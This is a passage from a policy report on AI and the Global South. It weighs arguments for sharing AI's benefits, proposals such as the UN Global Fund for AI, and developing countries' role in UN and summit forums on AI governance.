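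Health has many more publications, but by the World Bank's count, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Results in rural public clinics, where many of the poorest patients go, could be quite different from those at a private chain in Nairobi.

Long-term effects on skills are also unclear. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on the tool could lose the habit of reasoning for themselves. The earlier Penda study offers some evidence against this, as the share of visits in which the officer's first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent. The officers were apparently learning what triggered the warnings. But that study lasted less than three months, and skills may take years to fade.

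The newest of these trials used models that are at least two generations old, so today's systems should give better advice. It is unclear whether poorer users would benefit most. The struggling shop owner would benefit if the advice contained fewer bad ideas to choose from, but someone who cannot get online would not.

Finding out whether richer or poorer users gain more from AI will take larger trials, not just more of them. A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between the two groups' gains as it needs to detect an average gain of the same size. Donors who want an answer have to fund the larger sample at the start, because nobody can add participants afterwards.

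## Benefit sharing: what is owed and how it could be paid

The countries that most need coaches, internet connections and language tests have the least money to pay for them. Benefit sharing would pass part of the gains from AI to countries that do not control it. Its supporters disagree about whether this would be a gift, repayment of a debt or part of a bargain. They point to what poorer countries need, what those countries contribute, the harm they suffer and the safety limits they might accept in exchange. Each of these reasons favours different recipients.

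### Need

1. Many people lack basic things such as adequate food, health care and schooling.
2. AI can help provide them, at a cost to its owners that is small compared with the gain.
3. Anyone who can meet a basic need at such a cost ought to do so.
4. So the owners of AI ought to share its gains with people in need.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend a broader version of this. They hold that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to build it, though they accept that inventors may deserve more than others. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the duty he argues for would fall on his own employer.

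One objection is that a sick child needs a nurse and medicine before a chatbot. The later trial in Nairobi's clinics did not show that an AI tool helped patients recover, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that people don't yet need AI for most of their basic rights. They reply that other help is not arriving, and that when governments fail to act, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. This is a good answer to a company that says poverty is the government's job, but it doesn't show that the company should give AI. If a million dollars would improve health more as cash than as model access, the argument from need supports giving cash.

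The claim also ends when the need does, so Malaysia has much less of a claim than Malawi. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add arguments that still apply once the need is met, such as the unfairness of letting birthplace decide a person's prospects. Those arguments are easier to reject, because many people agree that this is unfair without accepting that they must pay to correct it.

### Contribution

1. People in developing countries supply labour, data and minerals that AI companies use.
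2. People who contribute to a joint product deserve a fair return.
3. Many of these people have received less than that.
4. So AI companies owe them more.

The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) describes the labour behind AI models as "devalued" and "dehumanising". It gives no pay figures, but TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI so that its software could learn to recognise such material. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour from a contractor, Sama, which OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour. Sama answered that the $12.50 also covered buildings, managers and benefits, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

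The work can also make people ill. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama and were suing their former employers. Moderation is a different job from labelling text for an AI model, but both involve hours of reading or watching the same kind of material.

A company that has paid the agreed price can object that it owes nothing more, just as a car maker owes a steelworks no share of its profits. This holds only if the seller had reasonable alternatives and knew what the work would involve, and some of the Kenyan labellers had neither the alternatives nor the knowledge. Paying them properly would have cost very little. TIME put the contracts at about $200,000 in total, which buys 16,000 hours at $12.50. Another $5 an hour for the workers would have cost about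 $80,000. This argument supports better wages and medical care from the companies concerned much more than it supports a global fund, which would mostly pay people who never labelled anything.

Minerals raise a similar problem. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly 40 percent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors on server boards. Makers of phones and cars buy it too, so AI companies account for only part of the demand. Since 2024 a rebel group, M23, has taxed the trade from some of the richest mines, so a payment to the country could easily fail to reach the miners.

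Data is the hardest contribution to price. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody can trace who added what to the world's stock of knowledge, so it is more practical to share the gains with everyone. That is reasonable for text from the web, but labelling companies have payroll records that show who worked for them. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks governments to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries control its use and profit from it.

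The price of the data would then depend on how governments measured it. So little web text is in African languages that payment by volume would give their speakers almost nothing. But an extra hour of recorded Hausa probably improves a model more than an extra hour of English, because the model has so little Hausa, so payment by usefulness would favour these languages. A data trust, which licenses data to developers for a percentage of their revenue, could pay this way. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of the subject, lists data trusts among ways to share data while paying those who provide it.

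### Compensation for harm

1. AI companies impose losses and risks on people who neither agreed to them nor share the profits.
2. Whoever gains by imposing a loss or a risk on others owes them compensation.
3. So AI companies owe compensation to the people concerned.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention imposed risk as a possible ground for benefit sharing but don't develop it. It fits some harms better than others. A firm that invents a better machine doesn't normally compensate its rivals' workers, so a dismissed call-centre agent in Manila has a stronger claim on her government than on OpenAI. A family living beside a dump of discarded servers has a better case against the servers' former owners than she has against OpenAI.

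The main difficulty is proving which company's tool caused the harm. If a fraudster in Accra clones a voice, he could have used any of a dozen tools, and the victim can't show which one. Other industries have dealt with this through pooled funds. For example, companies that receive oil by sea pay into an international compensation fund according to how much they receive. The fund pays the victims of a spill when the shipowner cannot, regardless of whose oil it was. AI companies could pay into a similar fund according to their revenue. Careful firms would then be paying for careless ones, and companies would object to this, but the fund could charge higher rates to firms with worse records.

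A risk makes a country worse off even before anything goes wrong. The hypothetical country described earlier would need twenty days to restore electronic payments after a cyberattack. If AI raises the yearly chance of such an attack from 5 to 8 percent, the expected loss rises from 1 day of payments a year to 1.6. Engineers and early access to a model that finds security flaws before attackers do would help the country more than cash compensation.

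### Exchange for safety limits

1. Some dangers from AI cross borders, so the leading AI countries need others to accept limits on it.
2. Accepting limits costs a country something, such as a data centre it cannot host or a model it cannot use.
3. A government will bear that cost only if it gets at least as much in return.
4. So countries that want the limits should offer a share of the benefits.

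This argument appeals to self-interest, so it is the only one of the four likely to persuade a government that feels no duty to foreigners. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists shared resources and technology as an incentive for countries behind the frontier to join a treaty. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers why the United States might offer money or monitored access to its best models for the same purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent, since most countries gave up nuclear weapons under it and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

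A bargain, however, benefits countries that have something to offer. Malaysia hosts large data centres and could agree to inspect them, while Chad could offer little more than its signature on an agreement. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a powerful country could use shared benefits to pressure recipients. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* predicts that benefit sharing, on its present course, will strengthen the dominance of the United States and China.

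A treaty could reduce both problems by giving every signatory a fixed entitlement, which an independent body could suspend only if that country broke the safety terms. That would stop a donor from cutting off a country over an unrelated vote at the UN. But nobody could force the donor to keep paying, so the protection would last only as long as the donor wanted the treaty. An exchange works best for countries whose cooperation the leading powers need, so it would be a mistake to make the poorest countries rely on it.

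### What could be shared

Dennis and colleagues divide the options into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table splits the resources further because they differ most in whether the giver can take them back.

| What is shared | Who controls it | Whether the giver can withdraw it | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The donor, then the recipient | Only payments not yet made | Low |
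| Compute time | The cloud company or the cluster's host | Yes, at once | Moderate, since users could train or run a harmful model |
| Access to a hosted model | The developer and its government | Yes, at once | Moderate, since the developer can watch for misuse and block it |
| Technology, such as weights and training methods | Whoever has a copy | No | High for the most capable models |
| Training for people | The trainees | No, though future places can go | Low for most subjects |

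Goods that a giver cannot withdraw do the most for a country's independence. Of these, advanced technology can also do the most harm if misused. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile redistribution and technology transfer with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. These aims rarely conflict for most of what a clinic or school needs, because a model that reads X-rays or teaches fractions is of little use to a terrorist. The conflict becomes serious for models that can find software flaws or help design a pathogen.

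One advantage of money is that countries can spend it on whatever they lack, including electricity, but a ministry could also misuse it. Dennis and colleagues point out that donors could send cash directly to individuals, but a foreign company that pays a large share of a country's households would have a lot of power there.

Compute time, which India already subsidises for its own developers, is easy to grant in small amounts and easy to stop. It has little value without engineers and data.

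Developers could share access to their models by charging less in poorer countries. In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading developer charged less in poorer countries, partly because customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. Months later OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees, or less than $5, so disguised locations were a smaller obstacle than they seemed. Such a discount also helps the company win customers, and the company can end it once it has enough of them.

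*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a more ambitious approach in which an international body would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries underserved by the market. The body could bargain with developers on behalf of many small countries at once. But developers would still run the best models on their own servers, and their governments could still order them to cut off access.

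Several countries, including China, offer training places to people from developing countries. Training gives a country skills that foreign governments cannot withdraw, but the trainees can leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there. A government that pays for degrees without creating jobs may be training researchers for foreign laboratories.

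Some economists would question the need for benefit sharing, because AI is getting cheaper and spreading through ordinary sales. Dennis and colleagues take this argument seriously, though it is more convincing for India than for low-income countries, where most people are still offline. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with basic digital infrastructure and with applications for health, farming and education, which carry little risk and would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

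### The Global Fund for AI and other proposals

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a Global Fund for AI that would give the least equipped countries a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. A UN advisory body recommended the fund in September 2024. Guterres set out a design for it the following July in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

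The design sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from the bottom tier to the next in two to four years. At that point a country would have a national strategy, some computing power in a university or ministry, and a few pilot projects. Governments and foundations would pay into one pool. A committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide spending, and independent experts would assess each proposal. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

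Even the larger sum, $3 billion, would be small if the fund had to serve every country that qualifies. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Divided equally among them over four years, the money comes to about $8 million per country per year. At the hypothetical rate of $20,000 per chip per year used earlier, that would run 400 chips and leave nothing for teachers or data. It would be plenty for a small island state but very little for Ethiopia, which has well over 100 million people.

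In February 2026 Guterres told the New Delhi summit that his target was $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). It is also less than 1 percent of what private investors put into AI in 2025. The obstacle is donors' incentives rather than the cost. Each donor would rather another paid, as with the shared test suite, and a donor that runs its own programme can choose the projects and take the credit.

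Progress on the fund has been slow. After the 2025 report, Guterres said in a speech published by the United Nations that he would "soon begin consultations" on it. In July 2026 he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). On 23 November a special summit on AI safety in Barbados urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). No pledge to the fund is publicly known. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

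The UN modelled the AI fund on a global fund against AIDS, which was set up much faster. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called for the AIDS fund in April 2001. The rich countries of the G8 pledged $1.3 billion that July, and the fund opened in January 2002. It has since paid out more than $65 billion. But AIDS was killing millions of people a year, and effective drugs already existed. Donors to the AI fund have far less evidence of what their money would achieve.

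Other proposals and programmes show a similar gap between the money requested and the money pledged. Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, reports that Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, has proposed a $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort.

| Fund or programme | Sum asked | Sum pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | None publicly known |
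| Africa AI Fund, backed in Kigali in 2025 | $60 billion | No published total |
| Adesina's fund, proposed in November 2026 | $10 billion | None publicly known |
| Gates Foundation's AI work | None | At least $1 billion over two years |
| British-led programme for Africa, 2023 | None | About $100 million |
| American-led partnership, 2024 | None | $100 million |

The donors with pledged money run their own programmes. The Gates Foundation's is by far the largest. About 40 percent of its money will go to education, including in the United States, 40 percent to health, and 10 percent each to farming and to digital infrastructure such as language data, according to 江 (2026), in *盖茨基金会承诺投入10亿美元，推动公平普惠的AI发展与应用*, a Chinese report on the commitment. The foundation has also brought together 60 partners, including Anthropic and Google, to improve AI in neglected languages. Pollard (2026), in *Gates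 Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that the partners were still working out how to govern the coalition. The money will support useful work, but the foundation decides what to fund.

The UN report also suggests less common sources of money. For example, large technology platforms could volunteer 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. The report compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments such as France's made that charge compulsory, and a voluntary one would probably raise much less.

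Bonds are another option. Donors have signed binding pledges to fund the vaccine alliance Gavi over 10 to 20 years, and investors lend against those pledges so that Gavi can spend the money early. The binding pledge is worth copying, but the long repayment suits AI less well than the UN report suggests, because donors would still be paying in 2045 for chips scrapped in 2032. Long repayment would make more sense for power lines and cables.

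AI developers could also commit in advance to giving away part of their profits above a very high threshold, as the Windfall Clause proposed in 2019. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits exceeded $1 trillion, which no company has come near. Companies would therefore give up little by signing, but people who need help this decade would probably get nothing. OpenAI capped its investors' returns with a similar aim, but it dropped the cap in 2025. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, though in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's longstanding target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

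The South Centre, which supports the Global Fund, asked in its July 2026 statement for a move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". A fund could report a measurable result, such as training 5,000 officials, without anyone knowing whether they did anything differently afterwards. A better target would be that Malawian universities get 200,000 chip-hours a year and use at least 70 percent of them. The UN design includes public decisions, yearly reports and independent evaluation, but its financial reporting would be "in the aggregate", covering the fund's overall spending. A Malawian auditor could not use such figures to check what the fund had bought in Malawi, so the design falls short of what the South Centre asked for.

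### A formula from the law of the sea

Governments have written a binding formula for sharing gains before. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and the Convention on the Law of the Sea followed in 1982. Under Article 82 of the convention, a coastal country keeps the oil, gas and minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles from its coast, but must pay a share through the International Seabed Authority. The Authority passes the money on with particular regard to the poorest and landlocked countries.

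The country pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it pays 1 percent of the value of production, and the rate rises by one point a year until it reaches 7 percent in the twelfth year, where it stays. If a field produces oil worth $1 billion every year for twenty years, the country pays $840 million, or 4.2 percent of the total value. Real oil fields decline, however, and if the same field's output falls by 10 percent a year, the country pays about $223 million on $8.8 billion of oil, or 2.5 percent.

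By the end of 2025, more than forty years after governments agreed on the formula, no country had paid anything under it, because no site had reached its sixth year of production. Canada was the most likely to pay first, for the Bay du Nord oil field off Newfoundland, but the Norwegian company Equinor postponed the project in 2023.

Mining of the deep seabed beyond any country's shelf has also brought poor countries very little. The 1982 text would have made mining companies sell their technology to an international mining enterprise and to developing countries. Industrialised countries refused to join on those terms. In 1994 governments removed the compulsory transfer and most of the enterprise's guaranteed funding, and many rich countries then joined, though the United States still has not. Commercial mining had not begun by the end of 2025, so even the original terms would have produced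 no royalties.

Copying the seabed formula for AI would be a mistake because it requires no payment in the first five years. If a model earns $10 billion in its first year and its revenue halves every year after that, it earns 97 percent of its lifetime revenue in those five years. A formula for AI would have to charge from the first year and apply to a company's whole revenue, so that replacing one model with the next did not restart the payment schedule. The governments that host the companies would resist such a charge much more strongly than a future charge on oil that nobody had yet found.

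## A say in international rules

A charge on AI companies' revenue would need the agreement of the governments that host those companies, so developing countries would have to argue for it in some international forum. Until recently they had few seats in such forums. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN count in which only the rich countries of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI governance, and about a hundred countries belonged to none.

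Developing countries have gained many seats since then, but a seat can bring a lot of influence or almost none. Participation can be divided into four levels.

| Level | What the country achieves | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Being present | Its delegates attend and may speak | The attendance list |
| Being heard | Its argument affects the discussion or the text | Its statement, compared with the final text |
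| Setting the agenda | The forum takes up a subject because the country wanted it | The programme, and who proposed each item |
| Changing the outcome | A government or company acts differently | Budgets, laws, contracts and access to models |

The European Union skipped the first three when it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model by going directly to the company. Few developing countries could do the same, which is one reason they care more about forums.

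### Two General Assembly resolutions

Developing countries are strongest in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. In 2024 China proposed resolution 78/311, on helping countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The United States also supported it, Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

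The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) probably won agreement easily because it obliges nobody to pay. China and its co-sponsors set the agenda, but the resolution does not change what any rich country must do. Its main verbs are "encourages" and "calls upon". It mentions the transfer of technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so companies can keep their methods to themselves without breaching it. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which suits China, whose companies face American export controls. Its most precise instruction was to the UN Secretary-General, who had to report on the difficulties of developing countries.

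Resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, went further by creating two bodies. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI, and governments, companies and civil society discuss it at a yearly Global Dialogue. Neither body may deal with military AI. Their secretariat must work within the UN's existing resources, and travel support for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary donations.

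### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the UN chose in four steps:

1. The Secretary-General published an open call. Candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest, and more than 2,600 people came forward.
2. After an independent review, he recommended 40 of them for their expertise and for a balance of regions and sexes. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN.
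3. The General Assembly appointed all 40 as a single list, for three years from February 2026.
4. The members elected one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The third step is usually a formality, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members cast no vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held. Here having more votes did change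 the outcome, since the Panel exists despite the objection of the country with the most AI companies.

Of the 40 members, 17 are nationals of Group of 77 countries, one is Mexican and two are Chinese. Eight are African. The Indian member is Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Ugandan member, for example, does not speak for Uganda, and members may work outside their home countries.

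The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent and all other countries share 10 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and government testers mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The Panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but little measurement of whether they work.

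Its best-known warning is about what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act on a danger, but by the time they have it, they may be too late. This is a reason to prepare rules early, although it doesn't establish which rules are needed.

The Panel's reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Governments that disagree about policy can therefore use the same figures, but delegations that often have no AI specialist have to decide what to ask for without the Panel's advice. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, add that the Panel seldom identified the companies and governments behind the harms it described.

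### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue, which followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions, over half of them from Asia and Africa. The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, promised in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that developing countries would have "full standing to shape outcomes".

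Attendance was high, though the counts differ. The co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The day after the meeting, the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Some of these figures may include people who registered but did not attend, or who followed online.

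Even the lowest attendance figure is a big change from an earlier UN estimate, repeated by the Panel, that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took no part in the major discussions of AI governance. If 163 countries came to Geneva, only about 30 UN members were missing. Aneja and Gupta count the United States as absent, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the country sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

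There is some evidence that governments were also heard. In the written submissions, they were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs then found "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
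- Gaps in infrastructure, computing, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring the existing efforts together.

Capacity appears in the first two areas. None of the four is about keeping advanced AI under control, although the programme had included a session on safe and trustworthy AI.

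None of this is binding. The resolution asks the co-chairs for their own summary, so governments did not have to negotiate or sign it, and the four areas include no funding amounts or deadlines. At a follow-up meeting of 180 people on 8 July, participants complained that they could not tell how contributions had shaped the result, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

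Costa Rica made the most practical proposal. It suggested that governments agree by 2027 on a minimum of "interoperability", meaning that their rules can work together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains what this could include, such as common terms, comparable risk categories, a shared format for incident reports and ways to evaluate models in many languages. A Kenyan developer could then document a product once and sell it in several countries. Chatham House accepts that such an effort cannot bind the United States or China, but Costa Rica and its neighbours could adopt the same format for incident reports without either of them.

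The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold intergovernmental talks to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Because governments can object to the wording of that text, it will be better evidence of who was heard than the Geneva summary.

### From safety to impact

The AI summits are a series held outside the UN, and each host decides what to emphasise. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* traces how their focus changed.

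| Summit | Signatories of the main text | Emphasis | Concrete result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 29 | Safety of frontier models | Britain's safety institute |
| Seoul, 2024 | 11 for a statement on safety science | Safety, innovation and inclusion | A plan for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | 61, without Britain and the United States | Innovation and public-interest AI | $400 million for Current AI, a public-interest project |
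| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 | Development and access | Seven voluntary initiatives |

India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, so developing countries took part in the AI summits from the start. They had little influence on the agenda until India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted its own.

The New Delhi Declaration is not enforceable and does not require its signatories to take any action. They agree that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, and they endorse open-source systems, energy-efficient infrastructure and respect for national sovereignty. They may also join any of seven initiatives. One is a charter on affordable access to basic AI resources. Another, the Global AI Impact Commons, is a platform for copying uses of AI that have worked in other countries, and the Trusted AI Commons collects tools and tests for safer systems. The others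 cover scientific institutions, social empowerment, retraining for workers and efficient infrastructure.

Supporters can point to the longer list of signatories and to subjects that Bletchley left out, such as jobs and the cost of access. Research ICT Africa welcomes this and thinks safety talks have neglected immediate harms, including targeted hate and damage to elections. But it calls the commitments "operationally thin". India's summit produced no new coalition of governments, and the declaration doesn't explain how a country without chips or capital would get them.

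Critics say the summit series has lost its original purpose. Chesterman describes "whiplash" between Bletchley and Paris, which many attendees compared to a trade show. He wants governments to set limits on AI that nobody could control or contain, but four summits have not produced any such limits.

Both assessments are fair, but developing countries are not to blame for the dilution. The emphasis was already shifting at the Seoul and Paris summits, and the Bletchley text was not binding either. Developing countries may lose the most from the change. Technical work on frontier safety continues in the network of safety institutes, whose only poor member is Kenya. At Bletchley, Nigeria and Rwanda could discuss loss of control with the governments that host the main laboratories. If the summits drop the subject, Nigeria and Rwanda will lose that chance, while Britain and Japan can still discuss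 it in the network.

India could have run a better summit by keeping a session on frontier risk and asking the institutes to brief all 88 signatories every year. This would have taken little away from its development agenda. Switzerland could still do this when it hosts the next summit in 2027.

### What civil society asked for

Three days before the Geneva meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance called the emerging AI order illegitimate and "neocolonial". They made five demands:

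- an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South without giving its people a say or a share
- "common but differentiated responsibilities" in international cooperation on AI
- action against the impunity of companies in the data and AI business
- rules on data that make the world more equal
- investment in computing power that is public and global

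The second demand comes from climate diplomacy. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, all countries share a duty to protect the climate, but those that have done more of the damage and can pay more must do more. Countries could use the same principle to decide who pays for the proposed Global Fund for AI. If they split its $3 billion in proportion to their share of computing power in the Panel's figures, the United States would owe $2.25 billion, China $450 million and all other countries $300 million combined.

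China's share would be difficult to agree on. China counts as a developing country under the climate convention and would probably want the same treatment here. A formula based on computing power would avoid that argument, because a country's payment would rise with its data centres whether or not it counted as developing. The United States would almost certainly refuse to pay, given that it opposed even a panel of scientists.

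The co-chairs' four areas cover only some of the issues civil society raised. They include computing power and human rights but not differentiated responsibilities or corporate impunity.

### Why the scope of the 2027 review matters

The Global Digital Compact, the UN's framework for cooperation on digital technology, is due for review during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that a procedural choice about the review could matter more than a landmark vote. The President of the Assembly appoints two diplomats to run the review, and they must decide how much it covers.

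In a narrow review, governments would go through the Compact's paragraphs and note what they had done about each. A wide review would also examine arrangements outside the UN. These include the G7's code for AI developers, the network of safety institutes, China's new cooperation organisation and Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies of chips and minerals. Each chooses its own members, and outsiders have no standing. At the G7 summit in June 2026, for example, France brought India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, but the leaders of the seven adopted the declarations.

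Schoemaker compares such groups to queues in which a poor country waits for computing power and standards on terms it cannot set. A wide review would be the only place where every affected country could judge all the groups by the same expectations. Schoemaker works for the UN's university, so he has some interest in a larger role for the UN, but his point about membership is correct. Uruguay's representative made a similar point for the Group of 77 and China in July, saying that the next divide would be about "the capacity to shape technology".

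A wide scope also has drawbacks. The members of Pax Silica have no duty to answer the Assembly's questions, and the United States would have more reason to obstruct a review that covered its own projects. Governments might then settle for vaguer language to keep every country involved. Schoemaker's idea of peer review could help. Governments already examine one another's human rights records at the UN, and they could review AI policies the same way, without any power to punish.

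The Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but the resolution names only two sessions of the Dialogue. Participants in the Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues understood that the New York session would be the last unless governments extend the Dialogue.

In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The year ends during the session that will review the Compact, which gives governments an occasion to adopt something. But after they agreed in September 2024 to create the Panel and the Dialogue, they took eleven months to settle the terms and almost six more to appoint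 the Panel's members. Independent oversight is much harder to agree on than a panel that cannot make recommendations. Guterres's successor may also have other priorities.

### Seats or skills

Some people would tell a poor country to ignore most of these meetings and learn to test and buy AI instead. Suppose its IT ministry has one official who understands the technology. In July 2026 she could have spent five days at meetings in Geneva and four at China's AI conference in Shanghai, plus time for travel and preparation. She would still have missed much of the Geneva programme, because the Dialogue overlapped with two other UN events.

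An official who spends days as a delegate in Geneva could use that time to test an AI product instead. The Panel cites a study in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An official with a few dozen test sentences and the power to refuse a contract could have stopped a hospital from buying that system the same week, which no delegate in Geneva could have done. Testing would also make her more useful in Geneva afterwards, because a delegate who has seen a system fail can ask for something specific.

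The claim is much weaker for problems that a buyer cannot test or refuse. The official's ministry had no contract that could have prevented the American order of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of two models. She also cannot examine the inside of a closed model without the developer's permission, which a small customer, unlike the European Union, is unlikely to get. Other people drafted the standards that she writes into a contract. Schoemaker points out that such standards contain their drafters' assumptions and that everyone else pays to adapt.

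So a country that can afford only one of the two should put skills first, as long as somebody else speaks for it. Uruguay's diplomats already speak for the Group of 77, and a regional body could pay for two or three specialists to follow the technical talks for all its members. These specialists could press only for what the members agree on, but the members probably agree on quite a lot about faulty products and access to models.

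The forums could also help with the testing. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to give regulators practical tools, such as purchasing standards and rules requiring developers to disclose information about their models. Developing countries could ask in New York for a standard contract clause requiring suppliers to publish their failure rates in each language they sell in. The clause would not need American or Chinese approval, and a health ministry could put it into its next contract.

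## An organisation led by one large member: WAICO

China is one of 193 members with equal votes in the UN General Assembly. It is also one of several dozen members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but it proposed the organisation, will host it in Shanghai and has more computing power than all the other members combined. It is hard to judge so far whether WAICO will serve its members or mainly China, because it has a treaty, signatures and offers from China, but no record of work.

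### From proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference released Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls AI "an international public good", the same day. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* says the proposal included training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models. By June 2026 officials in Beijing were speeding up preparations, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented as an answer to the Global South's call to close the AI divide.

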